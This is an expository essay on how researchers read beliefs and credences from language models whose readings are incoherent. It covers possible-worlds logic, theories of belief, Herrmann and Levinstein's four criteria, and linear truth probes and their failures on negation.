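# Reading beliefs from a model whose internal states are logically inconsistent

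## What it means to read a belief, and why inconsistency is a problem

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a chatbot builds its answer by picking one token after another using these probabilities. Any system trained to predict its data is called a predictor. The model computes each prediction from the incoming text through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and anyone with a copy of the model can record all of them.

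Researchers want to infer what a model takes to be true from its internal states and its answers. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding the concepts inside a model is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a whole statement found in the model might be something it believes or something it aims to bring about. Chalmers proposes a long-term goal of keeping a running log of a system's attitudes, with entries such as a judgement, at strength 0.8, that a certain chess move wins. In early 2025 he knew of no broad and reliable technique for doing this.

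Researchers work with readings, the numbers or verdicts that a measurement assigns to statements. They can ask the model a question and record the probability of "yes", or they can apply a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Either way, the reading is only evidence of a belief, and it can be wrong. According to Chalmers, a network's weights, which are fixed after training, hold the beliefs it is not currently using, and its activations hold the judgements it is making at a given moment. A probe on activations can therefore miss a belief that the current input has not brought into use.

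Full belief means taking a statement to be true, without degrees. Credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* illustrates both with Sophia, who fully believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria and believes this more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more inhabitants than Budapest. For full belief, the entry says Sophia can believe a statement, believe its negation, or suspend judgement. It notes that she might conceivably believe both the statement and its negation, but gives that case no name because most theorists agree that she ought not to, although it is the case that needs the most attention with language models.

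People attribute beliefs because beliefs help to predict and explain action. Chalmers defends attributing them to AI systems for the same reason, arguing that a system with a goal will tend to do what it believes will achieve the goal. But if we read a model as believing both that a file is safe to delete and that it is not, we can't use those beliefs to predict whether it will delete the file. The standard picture of belief also doesn't allow for contradictory beliefs like these.

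### Belief as what remains possible

Suppose that only two statements about a bridge matter. Statement A is that it opened before 1900, and statement B is that it carries trains. There are four possibilities, which philosophers call possible worlds: both statements are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. A possible world in this sense has to settle only the facts that matter in the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a similar example with four worlds, in which a hen and a dog may or may not be in a yard, and explains that any attitude divides the worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not.

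Let D be the set of worlds that a believer has not ruled out. On this picture, a person believes a statement exactly when it is true in every world in D. Now suppose P entails Q, which means that Q is true in every world where P is true. If someone believes P, then P is true in every world in D, so Q is too, and that person also believes Q. This holds however long the proof from P to Q is. It also holds for several premises. If someone believes both P and R, then both are true in every world in D, and so is anything that follows from them together. A logical truth is true in every world, so everyone believes it.

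This picture implies logical omniscience, which means believing every logical truth and every consequence of what one believes. Every set of beliefs is then deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything its members entail.

Contradictory beliefs are a bigger problem for this account. If a person believes both A and not-A, the first belief removes every world where A is false and the second removes the rest, so D is empty. Every statement holds throughout an empty set because there is no counterexample, so the account, taken literally, implies that the person believes everything. Requiring D to contain at least one world avoids this, but then nobody can believe a contradiction. A language model that affirms A after one prompt, denies it after another and still answers unrelated questions sensibly fits neither description.

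People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs either. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of first-year students who believe the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, but not Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them. In the 1962 book that laid the foundation for the possible-worlds treatment, the logician Jaakko Hintikka had already warned that a person may fail to see that one statement entails another. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, later called logical omniscience "obviously mistaken" as an assumption about people, and this seems a serious objection to the whole approach.

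*Logical omniscience*, by the philosopher Schwarz, gives the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. When someone explains the checkmate step by step, each step is something the player already knew. On Schwarz's account, the player had all the information but had not put it into the form needed to choose a move, so the problem is access rather than ignorance. He also warns against treating credence as something we observe. We observe a wrong move, or a remark such as "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", and theorists use credence to explain it. The warning also applies to machines, where we observe a number produced after a certain prompt.

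It is tempting to blame all this on the bookkeeping with worlds. But Bjerring and Tang also set out a route to omniscience that starts from a view of what belief is, due to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his view, to believe P is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P is true. If P entails Q, then under those conditions one is in that state only if Q is true as well, so the state counts as a belief in Q too. This matters for probes. A researcher who trains a classifier on activations takes some internal pattern to stand for P because the pattern goes along with P's being true. A pattern that occurs only when P is true also occurs only when Q is true, for every Q that P entails. Correlation alone therefore cannot establish that a model believes P while missing the consequence Q; for that one has to look at what the model does with the pattern. (Chalmers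 makes a related distinction between theories of content that rely on the information a state carries and those that rely on its use.)

Two provably equivalent sentences are true in the same possible worlds, but someone unaware of the equivalence might accept only one of them. For this reason, some philosophers take sentences to be the objects of belief. Readings also attach to sentences, so equivalent sentences can get different readings even where an account based on possible worlds counts only one belief. But most formal theories require a rational believer to treat equivalent sentences alike, and under that requirement it makes no difference whether beliefs attach to sentences or to worlds.

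### Four readings that no distribution produces

To represent credences, we give each world a weight of at least 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Credences are coherent if a single distribution of weights could produce all of them. Coherence again requires a form of logical omniscience. A logical truth is true in every world, so it gets credence 1. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world where P is true, so Q is at least as probable as P. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true in each world, so their credences must sum to 1. This last requirement is called negation coherence.

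"A and B" cannot be more probable than A or than B, and its probability cannot be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. The lower limit holds because the worlds where A fails have total probability 1 − P(A), and those where B fails have total probability 1 − P(B). Together these worlds have probability at most 2 − P(A) − P(B), which leaves at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 for the worlds where both are true.

Now take a language model that yields these four readings about the bridge. The numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand.

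| Statement | Reading |
|---|---|
| A (the bridge opened before 1900) | 0.8 |
| not-A | 0.4 |
| B (the bridge carries trains) | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.3 |

Suppose the readings are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.3 for "A and B", and 0.4 for not-A. If they are coherent, there are weights for the four possible worlds that match the readings and add up to 1. The world where both statements are true must weigh 0.3, so the world with A alone weighs 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the world with B alone weighs 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The reading of 0.4 for not-A then leaves 0 for the world where neither is true. These weights add up to 1.2, so the readings are incoherent. Dropping the reading for not-A does not help, because the other three are already incoherent: given 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, "A and B" should be at least 0.5. Dropping the 0.8 does help, since the other three readings are coherent with a credence of 0.6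 in A. That doesn't prove the 0.8 is faulty, and it may even be the only accurate reading.

A set of full beliefs is *inconsistent* when no possible world makes all of them true. Suppose a model affirms that a bridge opened before 1900, affirms that it carries trains, and denies that it both opened before 1900 and carries trains. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot, so a researcher who checks statements only in pairs will miss the inconsistency.

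*Missing consequences* are statements that follow from a model's beliefs but that the model does not believe. For example, a model might affirm that the bridge opened in 1887 but neither affirm nor deny that it opened before 1900. Its beliefs are still consistent, because some possible world makes them all true. If the model instead denied that the bridge opened before 1900, its beliefs would be inconsistent as well as missing a consequence.

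*Negation incoherence* occurs when the credences in a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, as with 0.8 and 0.4. Some theories of partial belief relax this rule. In Dempster–Shafer theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, degrees of belief measure how far the evidence supports a statement. Support for A and for not-A may sum to less than 1, with the shortfall representing ignorance, but it may not sum to more than 1, so this theory also rules out 0.8 and 0.4.

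A model's full beliefs can seem to lack a logical consequence even when its credences are coherent. Suppose a model fully believes whatever reads above 0.65. It then believes A and believes B but not "A and B". Coherent credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 would give the same pattern. The reading of 0.3 for "A and B" is incoherent because it is below 0.5, the lowest value that the readings for A and B allow. Epistemologists have long disagreed about how full belief relates to credence, and whether a researcher concludes that a consequence is missing can depend on which of several incompatible accounts they have adopted.

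### Coherent about text, incoherent about the bridge

It may seem odd that a machine whose whole output is a probability distribution should break the rules of probability. In one sense it never does. The last step of each forecast rescales the scores of all the tokens so that they add up to 1. The probability of a whole string then comes from multiplying along it, by what textbooks call the chain rule:

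P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the model's probability for one token given the tokens before it. At every step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the probabilities of all strings of a given length do too. (The same holds for texts of any length if the model is certain to end the text eventually.) This construction guarantees coherence over strings, even for a model with random weights. For example, the probability that a text contains the word "bridge" twice can never exceed the probability that it contains the word at all, although computing either number might require adding up more strings than any computer could list.

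Statements about the bridge are another matter, because a statement is not a string in this distribution. To get a reading of A, a researcher supplies the text "Is A true?" and records the probability of "yes". For not-A the text might be "Is A false?", and again the researcher records the probability of "yes". These are two conditional probabilities with different conditions:

P(yes | "Is A true?") = 0.8 and P(yes | "Is A false?") = 0.4

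When a language model is asked whether A is true, the probabilities of "yes", "no" and every other continuation sum to 1, and the same holds when it is asked whether not-A is true. But the chain rule doesn't require the two probabilities of "yes" to sum to 1. A valid distribution over strings can assign them any two values from 0 to 1, and a model that says yes to everything assigns 1 to both. Probe readings for A and not-A are also unconstrained unless the researcher adds a constraint, because the probe computes each reading from a different pattern of activations.

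A model can forecast text well and still give incoherent readings. If people in the training data mostly ask "Is it false that…?" when they already have good grounds for suspicion, and usually hear "yes", a good predictor will raise its probability of "yes" after that form of question. That probability is accurate as a prediction of text but wrong as a credence about the bridge. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. He suggests that a model whose verdict changes with the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief on the matter. That is a reasonable default for an answer that flips whenever someone rewords the question, but it fits less well when two answers are each steady and jointly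 incoherent.

One research programme starts from the predictor's distribution, which is coherent, and looks in it for hidden variables, or latents, that other predictors would have to share. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who assign the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them by different latents, each of which accounts for all the dependence between the observations. It proves that the first agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the second's, whatever the second's may be, exactly when the first latent is "natural". A natural latent meets two conditions: the observations are independent of one another given its value (mediation), and each observation alone is enough to determine that value (redundancy). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, since any one chunk of the gas reveals it and, given the temperature,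 distant chunks carry almost no further information about each other. A natural latent in the environment's true distribution is structure in the environment, but a mistaken predictor's distribution can have natural latents that the environment lacks. For example, a predictor that wrongly expects two sealed rooms always to be equally warm has a shared temperature among its latents, though the building has no such temperature. The paper does not discuss mistaken predictors, and it assumes one joint distribution over all the variables, because the two conditions are meaningless without it. The theorems still hold approximately when a distribution nearly meets the conditions, but they do require a distribution. A language model supplies one over strings, but the four readings about the bridge do not, so the theorems cannot be applied to the readings until someone explains or repairs them.

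A researcher first decides what conditions readings must meet to count as beliefs. The researcher then reads a statement and its negation from the model's internal states, scores the inconsistency across a larger set of related statements, and tests whether the model believes what follows from its beliefs. If the readings conflict, the researcher tries to find out whether they are noisy readings of one belief or accurate readings of conflicting beliefs. Conflicting beliefs may belong to separate contexts, each with its own consistent fragment of the belief state. Philosophers have other tools for cases where the model only fails to believe what follows from its beliefs, including impossible worlds, where the laws of logic don't hold. A researcher who still needs one consistent set can change some of the readings to make them consistent. The final question is which beliefs, if any, the results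 justify attributing to the model.

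## Deciding what readings must satisfy to count as beliefs

The incoherent readings of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A might come from a model that has muddled beliefs about the bridge, one that has no beliefs about it, or one that has sensible beliefs that the researcher measured poorly. Which of these is possible depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that beliefs are whatever best makes sense of a system's behaviour, so a system whose behaviour makes too little sense has none. Others hold that a belief is an internal state that plays a certain role, which it might still play alongside another state that contradicts it.

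### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Philosophers call the first view interpretationism. It grew out of a problem called radical interpretation, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis posed in the 1970s. Lewis asked how someone who knew everything about a man called Karl as a physical system could use that knowledge to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter has less information and, as Chalmers explains, sees only behaviour.

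The same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. If Karl takes an umbrella, he may think it is raining and want to stay dry, or think it is sunny and want to look foolish. Interpreters usually choose between these by a principle of charity, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) describes two versions. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the subject mostly believes truths, at least about obvious matters such as whether there are chairs in the room. Lewis's interpreter also attributes the mistakes that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. The two versions can disagree about a language model. If most of its training text gave the wrong opening date for the bridge, Lewis's version favours attributing belief in that date to the model, while Davidson's counts against doing so. But both philosophers held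 that a subject must be coherent to have any beliefs.

According to Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a more or less rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes and information. Wilder, a machine-learning researcher who applies this account to language models in a blog post, sees no way to avoid some such standard of rationality. Without one, an interpreter could make sense of any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and wants, and the attribution would predict nothing.

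Decision theory makes the same idea precise. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it maximised expected utility under a single probability distribution. If we call that distribution the agent's beliefs, they are coherent by definition, so the four readings about the bridge could not be a complete report of them.

Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin have tested one consequence on simple decision tasks. An agent's belief should sum up everything it knows about the unknown state of the world, so once we know the belief, learning the true state should not help us predict the agent's action. If it does help, the agent was using information that the supposed belief left out. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting such conditions, and he concludes that describing the models as having beliefs is useful for tasks like these. He adds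 that harder settings still need to be tested.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, quite simple creatures can have beliefs, with or without consciousness. Simon Goldstein, who defends the view with Harvey Lederman, holds that such beliefs are real and not just a manner of speaking. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, he compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if they belong to the best theory of geology, and belong to it if they help explain the geological data. In psychology, the corresponding data is behaviour.

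A charitable interpreter could explain the bridge readings by saying that the model has a credence of 0.7 in A and a general lean of 0.1 towards "yes". That accounts exactly for 0.8 on the question about A and 0.4 on the question about not-A. But subtracting the same 0.1 from the other readings leaves 0.6 for B and 0.2 for "A and B", and credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B require at least 0.3 for the conjunction. The interpreter has to add another hypothesis or admit some incoherence. This is a problem for charity as a method for studying inconsistency, because an interpreter can explain away any contradiction with enough extra hypotheses. The extra hypotheses therefore need evidence of their own.

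The interpreter must also decide which behaviour a reading should fit, because a model's choices and its account of those choices might point to different beliefs. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options described by graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model names as most important with the one that best explains its choices.

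### Beliefs as internal states with a job

For representationalists, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) puts it, to believe P is to have an internal item with P as its content and with the right causal powers. In a language model, the item might be a pattern of activations. Nothing in the definition so far rules out two such items with contradictory contents.

Whether a state counts as a belief depends largely on which causal powers a belief must have. *AI Wellbeing* objects that functionalism, the broad view that a state's role makes it a belief, doesn't settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies that role. If the role includes combining with other beliefs to yield conclusions, then a state that represents A but never combines with anything is not a belief, and coherence is again part of what belief requires. If the role is only to push answers about A towards "yes", a model can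 easily have contradictory beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the less demanding kind of account, proposing minimal conditions under which a system counts as having a belief even if it lacks much of what surrounds belief in humans. It treats a state that meets these conditions as genuinely mental.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many good theories of belief need no internal representation, but they look inside the model because they think the usual behavioural tests fail on language models. A researcher can find out whether a person thinks P is likelier than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. However, a researcher can record every activation in the model, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that language models had little behaviour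 to interpret, since they only output text and did no long-term planning. That argument is now out of date, because language models work as agents that run code and carry out long tasks. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* takes up Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and argues that internal methods are too fragile without behavioural evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

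### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met partially. The criteria apply to a candidate representation together with the method for decoding it, usually a probe.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. It matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. If the model's internal marks for true and false were often wrong without harming its performance, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, as Lewis might, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet.

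Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Testing accuracy requires statements with settled answers, which excludes statements about free will, most of economics and the future. On the remaining statements, many other properties coincide with truth, so a probe might have found "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners" and still score well. Early probes that did well on plain factual sentences failed once researchers added negations.

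To be coherent, full beliefs should be consistent or nearly so, and credences should obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should read the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also require richness, which means that a method that works for A and for B must also work for "A and B". They defend coherence partly on theoretical grounds, since the standard accounts of rational belief make credences coherent, and partly as good measurement, since two ways of measuring one attitude should agree. Most directly, they argue that if a model's readings for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" were far apart, it would be unclear what the model believed.

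A coherence test does not require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, so the credences in those two claims should sum to 1. However, readings can pass this test without being the model's beliefs. The property of being true in a given possible world, such as one where the bridge opened in 1950, obeys every law of logic. A probe that tracked this property would give perfectly coherent readings, many of them false.

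Uniformity means that the same representation, decoded in the same way, works across subjects. If one direction in activation space stood for truth in sentences about cities and the opposite direction stood for truth in sentences about numbers, the representation would fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the criterion is pragmatic. A model that tracked truth by a different method for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe that worked on settled questions to read its beliefs about unsettled ones. What counts as uniform may also change as methods improve. For example, if a model worked out "A and B" at a later layer than A, a theory of where to look for each kind of sentence would restore uniformity.

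A representation meets the use condition if the model relies on it, in the way proper to a belief, to work out its output. Without this condition, information decoded by a probe could count as a belief even if it made no difference to what the model does. Researchers usually test for use by altering the representation. For example, they push the activations for "Paris is in France" towards the false side and check whether the model then calls the sentence false. Testing for use in general is much harder, because true beliefs help both liars and honest speakers, who produce different outputs. A researcher who doesn't know the model's aims therefore often can't say how a change of belief should affect its output.

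The criteria are not weighted. Suppose the representation behind the bridge readings is accurate on other bridges, works on other subjects and influences the model's answers, but gives incoherent readings for A, B and "A and B". It does well on three criteria and badly on one. Herrmann and Levinstein would say it is less belief-like than a coherent representation that does equally well on the other three. That seems right, but it leaves open whether to still call it a "belief".

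### A test of all four

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four criteria. They trained linear probes, which read off a single direction, on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results) and on single attention heads (the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones). For accuracy, they found that large models strongly separate true from false. To test use, they steered the models by shifting activations along the probe's direction, which reliably changed the models' later behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that held across subjects. Coherence was the weakest result, moderate across models both with calibrated probes and with probes moved from one dataset to another. They found the results for single heads particularly encouraging and conclude that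 the models can have beliefs by some standard accounts, such as a minimal functionalism.

The steering result is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes. But steering along a direction that meant "agree with the user" would also change many answers, so steering supports belief only together with the other criteria. The evidence for uniformity is most convincing when a direction works on a subject that was absent from the probe's training data, because training on many subjects favours a direction that works for all of them.

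Moderate coherence is harder to interpret. Suppose we take readings for a hundred statements and their negations, where each pair should sum to 1. In one model, every pair sums to 1.1. In another, ninety pairs sum to exactly 1 and ten sum to 2. The average error is 0.1 in both, but the first model may just lean slightly towards "true" without being confused about any subject, while the second contradicts itself on ten. An interpretationist could attribute beliefs to both models about nearly everything, but not to the second on the ten subjects where it affirms both sides.

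### Whether a language model ought to be coherent

All this assumes that incoherence is a fault. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether it is. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. Something is irrational if it falls short of the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those norms do not apply to it, as with a toaster.

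Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model, one that has learned only to predict text, generally has no beliefs, even if it has representations. A belief is defective if it is false, but other representations are not. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant, for example, makes no mistake if they aren't one. A pre-trained model's internal states work as they should if they help to predict text. They may include a mostly true picture of the world, but a false and simpler picture that predicted the text better would not be defective.

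People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should be coherent. A pre-trained model learns from text full of contradictions, and modelling that text correctly may require incoherent outputs. This can happen even if each writer is consistent. Suppose one writer says a bridge opened before 1900 and carries trains, a second says it opened before 1900 and carries no trains, and a third says it opened later and carries trains. Two of the three say it opened before 1900, two say it carries trains, and two deny that both are true. A model that had learned what most writers say would reproduce these three inconsistent claims without making any error about its data.

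Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire a second purpose, and with it the standard of correctness that belief requires. Perception through a camera or pre-training on text selected for its truth might do the same. They admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, not necessarily what is true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, and it isn't obvious how much reward for truth would be enough.

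They have a separate doubt about credences, since a language model assigns its probabilities to tokens and not to statements. Their solution is to define credence by assent. Take the question "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability of all the answers that assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Let ds(p) be the total probability of all the answers that dissent. Then the credence in p is

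cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing in this way leaves out evasive answers. If a model assents to A with probability 0.60, dissents with probability 0.15 and otherwise declines to answer, its credence in A is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If it assents to not-A with probability 0.20 and dissents with probability 0.30, its credence in not-A is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. The two credences sum to 1.2, so the definition allows negation incoherence, as Hofweber and colleagues intend. They regard the link between denying a statement and affirming its negation as a requirement of rationality, so they keep it out of the definition of credence. They also leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p", so that they can ask separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

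A drawback of this definition is that the reading cannot be wrong about the credence, because the credence is defined as the reading under one form of words. On this account, the model with 0.8 and 0.4 has incoherent credences, which rules out the hypothesis that it has a credence of 0.7 and a lean towards "yes". Hofweber and colleagues say that they are defining only revealed belief and that the method fails for a model that can lie. I would add that it also fails for a model that answers too readily.

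For credences, they borrow an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

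The coherent pair is closer to the truth whether or not the bridge opened before 1900. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. So a model has a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but not if it aims only at predicting text.

A chatbot has had both kinds of training, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that this makes its contradictions hard to judge. A contradiction may mean that the model has failed to keep its beliefs coherent, or that it has accurately modeled contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how contradictory the pre-training text is, which nobody can do with text from the whole internet. Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that the usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence applies to these models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's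 evidence. But a model that aims at truth should still have coherent beliefs at any one time, however it acquired them.

### How much incoherence is too much

Readings need not be perfectly coherent to count as beliefs, because by that standard no human would have beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave one reason in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Checking beliefs for consistency with a truth table requires a row for every combination of true and false, which comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ rows for his example of 138 independent statements. Cherniak instead required a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and to sometimes remove an inconsistency that comes up.

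The word "some" in Cherniak's condition settles the extreme cases. A system that never draws any conclusion from A does not believe A, but a system that misses Fermat's Last Theorem may still believe the axioms of arithmetic. The cases in between are left undecided. The condition also concerns what a system does across many occasions, so four readings taken once can't show that a model fails it. A researcher would have to check whether the model ever uses A and B together, and whether it ever corrects itself when it encounters both A and not-A.

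Davidson set a different limit. In his papers on irrationality from the 1980s, he accepted that a person can believe P and also believe not-P, as long as something keeps the two beliefs apart, but he denied that anyone can believe the open contradiction "P and not-P". This suggests also taking a reading for "A and not-A". A model that gives 0.8 for A, 0.4 for not-A and nearly 0 for "A and not-A" looks like Davidson's irrational but intelligible person. If it also gave 0.4 for "A and not-A", it would be hard to say that it had understood the sentence.

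Wilder describes a range with no sharp boundary, from agents with no beliefs to perfectly coherent agents. An agent has no beliefs if its response in one situation reveals nothing about its response in another. Between these extremes, what matters is how much knowing one of the agent's beliefs helps predict its responses in other situations.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can give the same answer to a question every time, yet change it under mild interference from the surrounding text. The paper proposes a measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, that scores how well an answer fits the model's answers to related questions. Answers with high scores were more resistant to the interference. This gives anyone who attributes beliefs to predict behaviour a practical reason to check whether an answer coheres with related ones, as well as repeating the question.

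### Putting off the question of real belief

Researchers can do much of this work without deciding whether a language model really believes anything. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as that of a system that believes P. Interpretationists treat this as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. For example, a coding agent that quasi-believes it is writing for Linux will tend to call Linux libraries.

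His earlier proposal of generalised attitudes, in the paper on propositional interpretability, served a similar purpose for internal states. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, and we can say so without supposing that it has a mind.

A researcher who reads 0.8 and 0.4 about the bridge still has to deal with the inconsistency, even if they call the state a "quasi-belief" instead of a "belief". A quasi-belief also requires behaviour that someone can interpret, and unstable behaviour may support no interpretation. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that present models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though he grants that in some areas they are too inconsistent to have any.

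### A checklist to settle before measuring

A researcher who sets the requirements for belief after seeing the readings can nearly always find a standard that the model meets, or one that it fails.

- Which account of belief will the readings serve? An interpretationist needs varied behaviour, including choices as well as answers, and should say in advance which corrections, such as a lean towards "yes", count as fair. Someone looking for an internal state needs evidence of use. Under the assent definition the answer probabilities are the credences, so there is nothing further to find. The researcher should also say whether the supposed believer is the base model, one conversation or a persona.
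- Which statements will the test include? Accuracy needs statements with known answers that the model should know. Coherence needs related sets: for the bridge, at least A, not-A, B and "A and B", each in several wordings, and preferably "A and not-A" as well. Uniformity needs other subjects, some of them new to the probe.
- How much incoherence is tolerable? The spread of readings across harmless rewordings gives a floor, since a gap smaller than that spread is not yet evidence of anything. The purpose sets the ceiling. The readings of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A put the credence in A at either 0.8 or 0.6. If a decision turns on whether A is more likely than not, the two agree and the gap does no harm. If it turns on whether A is at least 0.7 likely, they give opposite advice.

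## Reading a statement and its negation from internal states

Checking a model's internal states for negation coherence requires one number for A and another for not-A. Researchers usually get these by writing statements in pairs, recording the model's activations on each statement, training a probe on some of the statements, and testing it on the rest, including negations. Choices in this procedure can produce a contradiction that isn't in the model or hide a real one.

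### From a pair of sentences to a pair of readings

The researcher starts with statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and writes the negation of each. About half of the affirmative sentences and about half of the negated ones should be true. If every true sentence in the training set were affirmative and every false one contained "not", a probe could score perfectly by detecting that word.

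The researcher then feeds each sentence to the model and records the activations at one layer and one token. Most use the last token, often the full stop, because the model processes text from left to right and only the last position can hold information from the whole sentence.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe. Their main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 32 layers, which yields 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. They subtract the average activation over the training sentences, call the result h, and fit a list of weights w so that the reading

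p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to 1 on true sentences and 0 on false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w define the truth direction: activations far along w give a reading near 1, and activations far the other way give a reading near 0.

Training the probe does not seem to create the direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on sentences about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0.

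These scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0 means the probe has the order exactly backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so it is a poor guide to coherence. A probe that gave 0.9 to every true sentence and 0.8 to every false one would have a perfect AUROC, though the readings for each statement and its negation would sum to 1.7 instead of 1. Measuring negation coherence therefore also requires adding up the readings for each pair.

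### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes of this kind in 2023, using small neural networks instead of a single direction. They used about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including cities, companies and chemical elements. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, to check that the probes had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. The probes did well on this test.

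In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA-30B. The probes were more than 80% accurate on plain statements but only 40% to 60% accurate on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where most did worse than chance. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies and the affirmative version of every test sentence to the training data, the probes still did badly on negated scientific facts. The researchers concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere.

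### Contrast-consistent search

One remedy for probes that fail on negation is to build negation into their training. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS needs no labels, so it can in principle be used on questions that no human can answer.

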